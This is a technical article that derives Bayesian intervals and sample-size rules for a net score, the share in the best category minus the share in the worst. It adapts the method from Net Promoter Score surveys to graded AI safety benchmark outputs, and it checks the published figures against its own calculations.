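# Bayesian intervals for a difference of category proportions, and their use in estimating unsafe AI outputs

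## What is a net score, and how would it describe graded AI outputs?

A net score is the share of cases in the best of three categories minus the share in the worst. The best-known example is the Net Promoter Score, which companies use to track customer loyalty. Companies normally survey only a sample of their customers, so the score has sampling error. *Bayesian inference for the Net Promoter Score* (Costa and Ponte, 2023) derives a Bayesian interval for the score and a rule for how many customers to survey. The algebra applies to any three ordered categories, and people who test AI systems for safety often grade outputs as unsafe, intermediate or safe. It is less clear whether the method still works for these outputs, because they are not collected the way survey answers are and the graders make mistakes.

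### The survey score

Fred Reichheld, of the consultancy Bain & Company, introduced the Net Promoter Score in a 2003 article in Harvard Business Review. A company asks its customers how likely they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. Customers who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. Reichheld grouped the answers this way because of how the customers behave afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* reports that promoters account for more than 80% of referrals and detractors for more than 80% of negative word of mouth. Other researchers dispute that the score predicts growth better than rival measures do, but Harvard Business Review's *Net Promoter 3.0* reports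 that two-thirds of the Fortune 1000 use it.

Write θ1, θ2 and θ3 for the true proportions of detractors, passives and promoters among all customers. The net score is then Δ = θ3 − θ1, which lies between −1 and 1 (companies usually multiply it by 100). There is a second way to reach the same number, which Rocks (2016), in *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'*, points out: code every detractor as −1, every passive as 0 and every promoter as 1, and take the mean. If a sample of n customers contains x1 detractors, x2 passives and x3 promoters, the mean is

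[(−1)·x1 + 0·x2 + 1·x3] / n = (x3 − x1) / n,

which is the share of promoters minus the share of detractors. So the net score is an ordinary average, and whatever statisticians know about averages carries over. The coding also makes plain what the score discards. A score of 0 can come from a population of nothing but passives, or from one that splits evenly between promoters and detractors, and that loss matters more when the bottom category holds dangerous outputs instead of lukewarm customers.

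### From counts to an interval

Suppose the true shares are 20% detractors, 30% passives and 50% promoters, and ten customers answer. The multinomial distribution gives the probability of each possible set of counts:

P(x1, x2, x3) = n! / (x1! x2! x3!) · θ1^x1 · θ2^x2 · θ3^x3.

The probability of drawing 2 detractors, 3 passives and 5 promoters is 2520 × 0.2² × 0.3³ × 0.5⁵, or about 0.085. A sample of ten thus matches the population proportions exactly about one time in twelve.

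In practice, the analyst knows the counts but not the shares. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the shares before seeing any answers. Combining the prior with the counts gives the posterior, which expresses what to believe afterwards. Costa and Ponte use a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. It has one parameter per category, and the parameters act like counts from an earlier survey. Setting all three to 1 makes every combination of shares equally probable, but a net score near 0 is still more probable than one near 1 because many more combinations produce it. The prior for Δ is triangular, with its peak at 0.

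Costa and Ponte illustrate the calculation with hypothetical data on financial services in Mexico: 136 detractors, 82 passives and 188 promoters. The raw score is (188 − 136)/406, or 0.128. Adding the counts to a prior of (1, 1, 1) gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (137, 83, 189). The mean of Δ under that posterior is 52/409, or 0.127, so the prior hardly matters with this many answers.

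The posterior also gives a 95% credible interval, a range that contains Δ with probability 0.95, given the model, the prior and the data. (The more familiar 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) Many ranges qualify as 95% credible intervals for the same posterior. Costa and Ponte use the highest posterior density (HPD) interval, in which every value has a higher density than any value outside. When the posterior has a single peak, this is also the shortest credible interval. In the Mexican example it runs from 0.038 to 0.206. The triangular prior alone gives an HPD interval from −0.776 to 0.776 (calculated from the geometry of the triangle, not taken from their paper), so the 406 answers cut the length from about 1.55 to 0.17.

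The choice of interval matters most when the posterior is lopsided. If ten answers include no detractors, then under the same flat prior, the posterior probability that the detractor share lies below t is 1 − (1 − t)^12. The 95% HPD interval runs from 0 to 0.221. An interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end runs from 0.002 to 0.265. It is longer and excludes zero, the detractor share that best fits the ten answers.

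### Grading AI outputs

In a typical safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators collect prompts, many of which ask for something the model should not provide. The model produces an output for each prompt, and a grader grades each output against a rubric, a written description of what each grade means. The grader may be a person, but in large evaluations it is usually another language model, called a judge.

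*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example. It covers 314 categories of risk, drawn from government regulations and company policies, with 5,694 prompts that language models drafted and people edited. One prompt asks for the steps to reverse-engineer a proprietary program and exploit its hidden weaknesses. An output that supplies the steps scores 0, even if it adds an ethical disclaimer, and a refusal in any form scores 1. GPT-4o graded the outputs using separate instructions for each category. Its grades agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

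*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) updated the prompts and categories and kept the three grades: 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. In the survey's terms, let θ1 be the true proportion of outputs that are unsafe (score 0), θ2 the proportion that are intermediate (0.5), and θ3 the proportion that are safe (1). The net score Δ = θ3 − θ1 is the safe proportion minus the unsafe proportion. Those who prefer a number that rises with harm can report −Δ, the net harmful rate. Both measures differ from the unsafe rate, which is θ1 alone.

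In fact the benchmark already reports a net score in a different unit. Its headline figure is the mean grade, and since the three proportions sum to one,

mean grade = θ3 + θ2/2 = (1 + Δ)/2.

Rearranging gives Δ = 2 × (mean grade) − 1. The paper does not make this conversion, but applying it to the published means gives net scores of 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (mean 0.89), −0.04 for DeepSeek R1 (0.48) and −0.66 for Mistral Large (0.17). The conversion also doubles the length of intervals, so a range of 0.05 on the benchmark's scale becomes 0.10 for Δ. This is easy to overlook when reading a sample size from a table made for the survey score.

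GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a perfect mean of 1.00 because filters on the providers' interfaces blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A net score of 1 correctly describes the service here, but it doesn't show what the models would have written.

### What the middle grade means

The middle grade for AI outputs is less clearly defined than the survey's middle category, passives, who are the people who answered 7 or 8. "Partial or evasive" covers both an output that gives half of a dangerous procedure and one that changes the subject and gives none of it, which is in practice a refusal. In the original rubric, Zeng and colleagues also assigned 0.5 to ambiguous responses, for which the grade may reflect the grader's difficulty more than anything in the output.

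If 100 outputs include 10 unsafe, 20 intermediate and 70 safe, the net score is 0.60. If all 20 intermediate outputs were harmless evasions, it would be fairer to count them as safe, which would raise the score to 0.80. If all 20 contained usable harmful advice, they would belong with the unsafe outputs, and the score would fall to 0.40. In general, how the middle grade is interpreted can move Δ by up to θ2 in either direction, and collecting more outputs does not narrow that range.

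Other current rubrics define the middle category differently. The harmlessness scale in *Pragma-VL* (2026) runs from −2 to 2 and gives positive scores only to refusals that include an explanation; a bare "I cannot help with that" scores 0. A model that complies with 10 of 100 dangerous requests and refuses the other 90 without explanation has a net score of 0.80 under the AIR-BENCH rubric. If the same outputs are sorted by the sign of their *Pragma-VL* score, the net score is −0.10.

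*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) uses "controversial" as its middle grade, for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed across applications. The team records refusals separately, which avoids one confusion. But it created the controversial training labels by marking examples that strict and loose versions of a classifier labeled differently, so the grade partly reflects disagreement between graders. Users can choose a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe or a loose mode that treats it as safe, which means choosing one end of the range in the example above.

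*SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages, includes the grader's uncertainty more explicitly. Its grading procedure spreads probability over five levels from safe to harmful, averages them into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and labels anything from 0.33 to 0.66 "sensitive". An output judged equally likely to be completely safe or clearly harmful scores 0.5, so it gets the same label as one that is certainly borderline. Coding such outputs as 0 in the net score is right on average only if half of them are really harmful and half are safe. If two-thirds are harmful and the rest safe, their average value is −1/3, and coding them as 0 makes the net score too high.

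A judge's middle label may not match the middle of the human scale. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared the two on 200 AIR-BENCH responses. Their judge gave 77 responses its apparent middle label, "non-refusal". The human grader gave the middle score to 3 of those 77 and the bottom score to 57. The net score of the whole sample, calculated from their table of counts, is 0.385 by the judge's grades and 0.09 by the human's. They concluded that the judge was usable for a two-way split into failures and non-failures, and they dropped the three-way scale.

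### What the survey model takes for granted

Using the multinomial distribution assumes that the answers are independent draws from one fixed population and that every label is correct. Surveys do not always meet these assumptions. Harvard Business Review describes firms that never send the question to customers whose insurance claims they denied, so the same formula is applied to a different population.

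Independence can fail in an AI evaluation when outputs from the same prompt or the same serving conditions tend to go wrong together. Broadwater (2026) treats repeated outputs as independent in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, but acknowledges that such correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. The assumption of a fixed population is doubtful because evaluators write and select the prompts. When *AIR-BENCH Live* replaced the 2024 prompts with new ones, the mean grade of DeepSeek V3.2 on English prompts fell from 0.69 to 0.49, which lowered its net score from 0.38 to −0.02. The labels may also be wrong, since a judge may mark an unsafe output as safe, whereas a customer who types 9 is a promoter by definition.

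## How does the Dirichlet-multinomial model give an interval for the difference?

We assume for now that the answers are independent draws from one population and that every label is correct. Calculating the posterior for Δ then takes only addition, and its mean and variance have short formulas. Only the exact endpoints of the shortest interval require a computer.

### Adding the counts to the prior

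The model has two layers. Given the true proportions θ = (θ1, θ2, θ3), the counts x = (x1, x2, x3) follow the multinomial distribution. The proportions themselves follow a Dirichlet prior with parameters α = (α1, α2, α3) and density

p(θ) = Γ(α0) / [Γ(α1) Γ(α2) Γ(α3)] · θ1^(α1 − 1) · θ2^(α2 − 1) · θ3^(α3 − 1),

where α0 = α1 + α2 + α3. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and the fraction in front only makes the total probability equal 1.

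By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the counts. Both are products of powers of θ1, θ2 and θ3, so the exponents add:

posterior ∝ θ1^(α1 + x1 − 1) · θ2^(α2 + x2 − 1) · θ3^(α3 + x3 − 1).

This is another Dirichlet density, with parameters α + x. Costa and Ponte mark the updated parameters with a star, so α1* = α1 + x1, and likewise for the other two. The three updated parameters sum to α0* = α0 + n.

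The prior carries as much weight as α0 answers, where α0 is the sum of its parameters, so a prior of (1, 1, 1) counts as three answers. A prior of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) counts as only 0.3 of an answer, but it puts most of the probability where nearly everyone belongs to one category, so the prior distribution of Δ is concentrated around −1, 0 and 1.

The journal version of the paper, *Minimum sample size for estimating the Net Promoter Score* (2024), adds a method for setting α0 from earlier information. It comes from the statistician C. J. Adcock and needs two independent estimates of the three proportions. If both estimates were draws from a Dirichlet prior with mean proportions m1, m2 and m3, the expected squared distance between them would be 2(1 − m1² − m2² − m3²)/(α0 + 1). The analyst sets this equal to the observed squared distance, uses the average of the two estimates for m, and solves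 for α0. Estimates of (0.32, 0.26, 0.42) and (0.27, 0.32, 0.41) are close together and give an α0 of about 211. If the second estimate is (0.15, 0.52, 0.33) instead, α0 drops to about 11. The method looks fragile because it infers the spread from a single pair of estimates, so two poor estimates that happen to agree would produce a strong prior.

### The mean and the variance

Under a Dirichlet posterior each proportion has mean αi*/α0*. The mean of the difference is the difference of the means:

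E[Δ] = (α3* − α1*) / α0*.

The variance needs one more ingredient. Write D for α0*²(α0* + 1). The standard results for a Dirichlet distribution are

Var(θi) = αi*(α0* − αi*) / D and Cov(θ1, θ3) = −α1*α3* / D.

Then

Var(Δ) = Var(θ1) + Var(θ3) − 2·Cov(θ1, θ3)
= [α1*(α2* + α3*) + α3*(α1* + α2*) + 2α1*α3*] / D
= (α1*α2* + α2*α3* + 4α1*α3*) / D.

The covariance is negative because the proportions sum to one. If the top share is higher than estimated, the bottom share is probably lower, and both errors change Δ in the same direction. Suppose the middle category is empty. Then θ3 = 1 − θ1 and Δ = 1 − 2θ1, so the standard deviation of Δ is twice that of θ1. An analyst who combined separate intervals for the two shares as if the shares were independent would get an interval for Δ that is too short.

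The 4 in the formula arises because the net score is the average of answers coded −1, 0 and 1. For any coding with weights w1, w2 and w3, the numerator is the sum of (wi − wj)²·αi*αj* over the three pairs of categories. The bottom and top codes differ by 2, so the term for that pair is multiplied by 2² = 4.

This general form is useful when the evaluator is unsure how to score the middle grade. If 10 of 100 outputs are unsafe, 20 are intermediate and 70 are safe, a (1, 1, 1) prior gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (11, 21, 71). Δ then has mean 0.583 and standard deviation 0.066, so the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations runs from 0.45 to 0.71. If the evaluator decides that intermediate outputs are mostly harmful and should count as −1/3 on average, the mean falls to 0.515 and the interval becomes 0.37 to 0.66. The new interval is slightly wider because safe outputs are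 now further from intermediate ones on the scale.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same algebra to language-model evaluation, with any number of grades and any weights. For a single question and weights of −1, 0 and 1, its variance formula reduces to the one above. But it gives every question its own Dirichlet posterior and then averages over questions. This suits the paper's experiments, where each model answered each mathematics problem 80 times, but not a safety benchmark that collects one output per prompt. With a (1, 1, 1) prior on every prompt, the prior counts as three extra grades alongside the single observed one, and the estimated net score shrinks to a quarter of the raw one. For 1,000 prompts with 100 unsafe, 200 intermediate and 700 safe outputs, pooling the counts gives 0.60 ± 0.04, while the per-question method gives 0.15 ± 0.02 (both calculated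 from the formulas). Hariri and colleagues prove that a uniform prior leaves the ranking of models unchanged, which still holds here because every model's score shrinks by the same factor. However, the score itself is badly wrong, and the interval does not reflect the error.

### Finding the shortest interval by simulation

With a mean and a standard deviation, the quickest 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. That treats the posterior as a normal curve. Costa and Ponte offer an interval of this kind in a spreadsheet, but they base their sample sizes on the HPD interval, which has no closed formula for Δ. They approximate it by simulation:

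1. Draw one set of proportions (θ1, θ2, θ3) from the Dirichlet posterior.
2. Compute Δ = θ3 − θ1 and store it.
3. Repeat N times, for example 1,000.

The stored values of Δ behave like draws from its posterior. The interval comes from a method in *Monte Carlo Estimation of Bayesian Credible and HPD Intervals* (Chen and Shao, 1999). *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Binomial Proportions* (M'Lan, Joseph and Wolfson, 2008) lists the steps. The method first sorts the draws from smallest to largest. With 1,000 draws, the first candidate interval runs from the 1st draw to the 951st, the next from the 2nd to the 952nd, and so on up to the 50th and the 1,000th. Each of these 50 candidates holds about 95% of the draws, and the shortest one is the estimate of the HPD interval.

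The method works only if the posterior has a single peak. The posterior of Δ has a single peak whenever every parameter of the Dirichlet posterior is at least 1, because the logarithm of the Dirichlet density is then concave, and so is the logarithm of the density of any weighted sum of the proportions. A (1, 1, 1) prior always meets this condition, since adding the observed counts cannot lower the parameters.

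With few draws, the shortest interval is noisy and tends to be too short. Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, found this bias when they computed intervals from 20,000 simulated samples of various sizes. It arises because the lengths of the candidate intervals vary by chance, and picking the shortest favours those that chance has shortened. They propose a smoothed version for models where each draw takes a lot of computation, but suggest taking more draws for simple models. The model for the net score is simple, and a laptop can make 100,000 Dirichlet draws almost instantly, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

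Liu and colleagues also point out that an HPD interval depends on the scale of measurement, so taking logarithms of the endpoints of the shortest interval for a quantity does not give the shortest interval for its logarithm. Converting between Δ and the mean grade of a benchmark does preserve the shortest interval, because the conversion is linear and multiplies the length of every candidate interval by the same factor.

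### The Mexican survey by hand

In the first quarter of the Mexican example, the posterior had parameters (137, 83, 189), which sum to 409, and a mean of 0.127. For the variance,

137 × 83 + 83 × 189 + 4 × 137 × 189 = 11,371 + 15,687 + 103,572 = 130,630,

and dividing by 409² × 410 gives 0.001905. The standard deviation is 0.0436, so the normal interval is 0.127 ± 0.086, or 0.042 to 0.213.

More than three-quarters of that numerator comes from the pair of extreme categories. Leaving out the covariance would cut the interval's length from 0.171 to 0.133.

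Costa and Ponte report an HPD interval of 0.038 to 0.206, whose endpoints are 0.004 and 0.007 lower than those of the normal approximation. Simulation noise is a better explanation for this difference than skewness in the posterior. With 1,000 draws, even the simple 2.5% and 97.5% points of this posterior have a standard error of about 0.004, and the endpoints of the shortest interval vary more than that. Skewness is very small with 409 prior and real answers, and a calculation of the third moment suggests that it moves the endpoints by less than 0.001. In this example, the hand calculation is probably closer to the true HPD interval than the published simulation is.

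The preprint misprints the counts for the second quarter. It repeats the first quarter's counts of 136, 82 and 188 and, using the first quarter's posterior as the new prior, reports an estimate of 0.131 with an interval from 0.072 to 0.192. Those counts would give a posterior of (273, 165, 377) and a mean of 104/815, or 0.128. *Minimum sample size for estimating the Net Promoter Score* gives different counts, 133, 96 and 190, and a posterior of (270, 179, 379). The mean is then 109/828, or 0.132, and the normal interval runs from 0.072 to 0.191. These match the reported figures to within simulation error, so only the preprint's counts were wrong.

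### The frequentist alternatives

Before this work, Rocks had compared confidence intervals for the same quantity. The starting point is the variance of a single coded answer,

σ² = θ3 + θ1 − (θ3 − θ1)².

The variance σ² is 0 when everyone belongs to the same category and has a maximum of 1 when the population splits evenly between the two extremes. The Wald interval is the sample net score plus or minus 1.96·√(σ²/n), with σ² estimated by putting the sample proportions into the variance formula. This interval can fail in small samples. For example, if ten outputs are all safe, the estimated variance is 0 and the interval runs from 1 to 1.

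The adjusted Wald interval repairs this by adding a few imaginary answers before doing the same calculation. Rocks tried several totals and several ways of dividing them among the categories. One version adds one answer to each category. Its centre is

[(x3 + 1) − (x1 + 1)] / (n + 3) = (x3 − x1) / (n + 3),

which is exactly the posterior mean under a (1, 1, 1) prior. The variances nearly agree too. Written in terms of the posterior mean proportions, the Bayesian variance is the same σ² divided by n + 4, where the adjusted Wald interval divides by n + 3. For the Mexican data the two intervals differ only in the fourth decimal place. At n = 5 the adjusted Wald interval is 6% longer.

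The score interval contains every value of Δ that a test does not reject. For each value, the test finds the proportions that best fit the data among those with exactly that net score, then uses the variance they imply to judge whether the observed score is too far from that value. Computing the interval requires an iterative search, though Rocks also evaluated simpler closed formulas based on the same idea.

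To compare the methods, Rocks sampled 10,000 sets of three proportions, spread evenly over all the possibilities. For each set and each sample size, Rocks simulated 10,000 surveys and counted how often the interval contained the true net score. Rocks also computed a weighted average that favours proportions like those of real companies, using weights from 1,098 distributions observed in 347,788 ratings of 236 companies over 14 years. The table gives the average coverage, in per cent, of intervals with a target coverage of 95%.

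| Interval | Company-weighted, n = 5 | n = 30 | n = 300 | Unweighted, n = 5 | n = 30 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 81.97 | 93.06 | 94.81 | 77.22 | 92.50 | 94.77 |
| Adjusted Wald, one answer per category | 96.23 | 95.14 | 95.01 | 96.42 | 95.45 | 95.06 |
| Adjusted Wald, extra weight on the middle | 95.05 | 94.84 | 94.96 | 95.16 | 95.06 | 95.00 |
| Iterative score | 96.73 | 95.13 | 95.01 | 97.17 | 95.25 | 95.01 |

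With 300 answers, the choice of method hardly matters. With 5, the plain Wald interval misses the true value about four times as often as it should. Rocks recommends the version in the third row, which adds 3/4 to the count of each extreme category and 3/2 to the middle one. Its centre is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet(0.75, 1.5, 0.75) prior. The iterative score interval is conservative in small samples, but its lowest coverage in the simulations was 83%, the highest minimum of any method tested.

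For AI outputs, the unweighted columns are the better guide. The companies' net scores averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.24, whereas the AIR-BENCH Live means convert to net scores as far apart as 0.78 and −0.66. There is no particular reason to expect a method tuned to typical American companies to work well on AI outputs, and Rocks gives a similar warning about using the intervals outside customer surveys.

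### How often the Bayesian interval contains the truth

If the true proportions were drawn from the prior and the data were then drawn using those proportions, an exactly computed 95% credible interval would contain the true Δ in 95% of cases, at any sample size. This guarantee is weaker than 95% coverage for each possible true value.

The coverage study in *Minimum sample size for estimating the Net Promoter Score* tests this weaker property. For each combination of ten priors and ten target lengths, the simulation ran 1,000 repetitions. Each repetition drew proportions from the prior, drew data at the recommended sample size, computed an HPD interval from 1,000 posterior draws, and checked whether it contained the true Δ. At the 95% level, coverage ranged from 0.930 to 0.963, and the paper notes that it was generally slightly below target. The average of the 100 results is 0.945, with a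 simulation error of only about 0.0007, so the shortfall is real, though small. Exact intervals would reach 0.95 here, so the shortfall probably arises because, as Liu and colleagues describe, the shortest interval from a limited number of draws comes out too short. The study is therefore a good check on the software, but it cannot show what happens when the prior describes the population poorly, because the same prior was used to generate the true proportions and to analyse the data.

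Rocks's results fill part of this gap, although the study did not include a Bayesian method. The adjusted Wald interval with one answer added to each category has the same centre as the Bayesian normal interval and almost the same length. From about 30 answers upwards, the Bayesian interval should therefore have nearly the same coverage, which averages near 95% for both sets of weights. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against normal approximations in small language-model evaluations. They simulated evaluations with independent questions and compared several intervals for a single success rate. With few questions, only the Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval (the score interval for one proportion) achieved their nominal coverage.

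Good average coverage can hide failures at particular values, and the extremes of the scale are the place to look. Suppose ten outputs are all safe. With a (1, 1, 1) prior the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 11), and three 95% intervals for Δ, all calculated directly from that posterior, are as follows:

| Interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.468 | 1.071 |
| HPD | 0.468 | 0.994 |
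| 2.5% in each tail | 0.388 | 0.970 |

The normal interval extends past 1, the highest possible net score. The HPD interval stays within the scale but excludes 1, the value that fits the data best, whereas the earlier HPD interval for a single proportion reached zero. A net score of exactly 1 requires both the unsafe and intermediate shares to be zero, and under this prior the density of Δ falls to zero at that point.

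So if a system's true net score is 1, the HPD interval never contains it, however many outputs the evaluator collects. An AI service could have such a score, since some of those tested in AIR-BENCH Live had filters that blocked every prompt. The exclusion matters little in practice, because the gap between the interval's upper end and 1 is only 0.006 after ten safe outputs and shrinks with more. An evaluator who wants to allow for a perfect score could report a one-sided interval from the posterior's 5th percentile up to 1. For ten safe outputs, that interval starts at 0.47, almost the same as the HPD interval's lower end.

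## How does the average-length criterion choose the sample size?

An evaluator has to decide how many outputs to collect before seeing any of them, but the length of the credible interval depends on how they are classified. Suppose the prior is (1, 1, 1) and the evaluator collects 700 outputs. If 350 are unsafe and 350 are safe, the 95% normal interval for Δ is 0.148 long. If 35 are unsafe, 35 intermediate and 630 safe, its length is 0.071. Under the average-length criterion (ALC), the evaluator averages the length over all the data sets that might arrive and chooses the smallest sample size that keeps this average within a set limit.

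### Averaging over data that have not arrived

The average weights the interval length for each possible set of counts by the probability of those counts under the prior predictive distribution. This is their probability before anyone collects data, when the true proportions are drawn from the prior. Under a (1, 1, 1) prior, every set of counts is equally probable. Ten outputs can divide among three grades in 66 ways, so ten safe outputs have probability 1/66, as does a split of 3 unsafe, 3 intermediate and 4 safe.

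Write ℓ(x) for the length of the HPD interval after counts x, and g(x) for the prior predictive probability of those counts. The criterion picks the smallest n for which

Σ ℓ(x)·g(x) ≤ ℓmax,

where the sum runs over all possible counts from n answers and ℓmax is the longest acceptable average. The analyst fixes the probability inside the interval in advance, usually at 95%.

The ALC is older than its use for the Net Promoter Score. Lawrence Joseph, David Wolfson and Roxane du Berger applied it to a single proportion in a 1995 paper in The Statistician, and M'Lan and colleagues extended that work in 2008. Medical researchers use it too. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* describes a trial of a treatment for infants with bronchiolitis. The researchers asked experts how likely hospital admission was with and without the drug, turned the answers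 into priors, and used the ALC to choose the sample size.

### The search and its results

Costa and Ponte find the sample size by simulation:

1. Set the limit ℓmax, the prior and the interval's probability, and start with n = 1.
2. Simulate 1,000 data sets of n answers. For each one, draw a set of true proportions from the prior, then draw the counts from the multinomial distribution with those proportions.
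3. For each data set, draw values of Δ from its posterior, find the HPD interval from the sorted draws, and record the length.
4. Average the 1,000 lengths.
5. If the average is at or below ℓmax, stop and report n. Otherwise add 1 to n and return to step 2.

On ordinary computers the search took between 47 seconds and five and a half hours, with the longest times for the shortest intervals. These are some of the sample sizes they report for 95% intervals:

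| Prior | Length 0.04 | Length 0.10 | Length 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4,085 | 655 | 164 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5,396 | 860 | 204 |
| (2, 5, 8) | 4,018 | 636 | 150 |
| (8, 5, 2) | 4,028 | 640 | 152 |

An interval of length 0.10 for Δ is roughly plus or minus 5 percentage points, the scale that companies use. Halving the length takes about four times as many answers, as with any average.

The (2, 5, 8) and (8, 5, 2) priors are mirror images, with expected net scores of equal size and opposite sign. They should give identical sample sizes, so the small differences between the bottom two rows are simulation noise.

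At a length of 0.10, the (5, 5, 5) prior needs 205 more answers than the (1, 1, 1) prior, even though it carries more information, because it puts most of its weight on populations where the three categories are about equally common. The variance of a single coded answer, V = θ1 + θ3 − (θ3 − θ1)², is 2/3 when the categories are exactly equal. The (1, 1, 1) prior is flat, so it gives a fair amount of weight to populations where one category dominates. V is small in those populations, and a modest sample produces a short interval, which lowers the average length. The (5, 5, 5) prior counts as 15 earlier answers instead of 3, but the 12 extra answers do little to offset its larger expected variance.

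### A formula for large samples

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer as the simulation and shows where it comes from. With many answers, the posterior variance of Δ is close to V/(n + α0). The interval is therefore about 2z√V/√(n + α0) long, with z = 1.96 for 95%. Averaging over the prior replaces √V with its expected value, E√V. Setting the result equal to the limit ℓ and solving for n gives

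n ≈ (4z²/ℓ²)·(E√V)² − α0.

M'Lan and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for a single proportion p with a beta(a, b) prior, which is the two-category Dirichlet. In this case, V is p(1 − p), α0 is a + b, and E√V is a ratio of beta functions, B(a + ½, b + ½)/B(a, b). For a uniform prior, a 95% interval and a length of 0.10, their rule gives a sample size of 235, and their exact calculation gives 234.

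For the net score under the (1, 1, 1) prior, E√V also has an exact value. Let s = θ1 + θ3. The pair (s, Δ) is then uniform, with density 1, over the triangle where |Δ| ≤ s ≤ 1. Since V = s − Δ², integrating √V over s first leaves

(2/3)·[(1 − Δ²)^(3/2) − (|Δ| − Δ²)^(3/2)],

and integrating that from −1 to 1 gives (4/3)·(3π/16 − 3π/128) = 7π/32, or about 0.687. For a length of 0.10, the factor 4z²/ℓ² is 1,536.6, so

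n ≈ 1,536.6 × 0.4723 − 3 ≈ 723.

Costa and Ponte report a sample size of 655. The same rule for the net score gives about 940 for the (5, 5, 5) prior, where they report 860, and about 700 for the (2, 5, 8) prior, where they report 636. The rule's figures are an independent check and do not appear in their papers. All of them are 9 to 10% higher than the published sizes.

The rule also explains why the required sample in *Minimum sample size for estimating the Net Promoter Score* first grows and then shrinks as the symmetric prior becomes stronger, and why it peaks at a larger α0 when the target length ℓ is smaller. In the formula, strengthening a symmetric prior raises (E√V)² towards its ceiling of 2/3, but α0 keeps growing and eventually outweighs that increase. The peak is near α0 = 3.4/ℓ, which is 34 prior answers for a length of 0.10 and 170 for 0.02.

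With a strong enough prior, the criterion requires no data. The (100, 100, 100) prior alone has a 95% interval about 0.18 long, so it already meets a limit of 0.20. If an evaluator used that prior without good evidence for it and collected no data, the resulting interval would reflect only the prior.

One way to guard against this is to use two priors. *Bayesian consensus-based sample size criteria for binomial proportions* (Joseph and Bélisle, 2019) distinguishes a design prior, which generates the data sets expected at the planning stage, from an analysis prior, which goes into the posterior. In the rule above, the design prior determines E√V and the analysis prior determines α0. Using (2, 5, 8) as the design prior and (1, 1, 1) as the analysis prior raises the sample size from about 700 to about 712, a small increase for a result that doesn't depend on the planner's expectations.

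### Why the published sizes come out too small

A gap of 68 answers is too large to come from the normal approximation, since the binomial rule differs from the exact figure by only one. Two features of the simulation are more likely causes, and both make the search stop early.

The search in *Minimum sample size for estimating the Net Promoter Score* used only 100 posterior draws per data set, which makes its intervals too short. With 100 draws there are only five candidate 95% intervals, and the bias towards short intervals that Liu and colleagues found is much stronger than with 1,000. The expected spacing of the most extreme values in a normal sample implies that the average length is about 4% too low. Because the sample size depends on the square of the length, this error lowers n by about 8%.

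The search also stops at the first n that passes. Each average comes from 1,000 simulated data sets whose interval lengths vary a lot, so it has a standard error of about 0.8%. Near the end of the search, one more answer shortens the true average by far less than that. The search therefore tests many sizes slightly below the right one, and eventually stops at one whose simulated average is low by chance. This matters more for short target lengths, because each added answer then shortens the average by a smaller percentage and the search tests more sizes close to the right one.

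Too few draws should lower the sample size by about the same percentage at every target length, whereas early stopping should lower it by a larger percentage as the target shrinks. The published shortfall does grow, from 8% at a length of 0.20 to 12% at 0.02. The table compares the published sizes for the (1, 1, 1) prior with approximate calculations of both effects.

| Length | Large-sample rule | After allowing for 100 draws | After also allowing for early stopping | Published |
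|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 178 | 160 | 160 | 164 |
| 0.10 | 723 | 660 | 650 | 655 |
| 0.02 | 18,139 | 16,650 | 16,000 | 16,034 |

The last two columns agree closely. At a length of 0.10, most of the gap comes from the small number of draws.

The paper's coverage study, which used 1,000 posterior draws, supports this. At n = 655 the average length was 0.1034, against a target of 0.10. The paper says such differences are in the third decimal place, but almost all of them are in the same direction, and for the (1, 1, 1) prior at 95% all ten average lengths exceed their targets. The rule predicts an average of 0.105 at n = 655, and the gap between 0.105 and 0.1034 is about what one would expect from the milder bias that remains with 1,000 draws.

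This matters little for a customer survey, because an interval of length 0.105 is as useful as one of length 0.10. At a length of 0.02, the sample size in the published table is about 2,100 answers too small, which could matter to someone paying for human grades.

M'Lan and colleagues had warned that, because of noise, simulated average lengths no longer fall steadily as n grows, which undermines a search that relies on a steady fall. They suggest computing the average length at a spread of sample sizes and plotting 1 divided by its square against n. The points lie close to a straight line, as the large-sample rule implies, so the analyst can fit a line and find the n at which it reaches 1/ℓ². They also recommend 2,000 data sets, 2,000 posterior draws for each, and at least five repeats to see how much the answer varies. Fitting a line keeps the search from stopping early but doesn't remove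 the bias in the lengths, so the larger number of draws is also needed.

The documentation for Eliardo Costa's later software for single proportions, *Bayesian Sample Size for Binomial Proportions*, notes that the simulated sample size may change from one call to the next and offers the closed-form rule from 2008 as an alternative. For the net score, the rule is easy to compute in a spreadsheet. With priors other than (1, 1, 1), E√V can be estimated with a few lines of simulation code, without computing any intervals.

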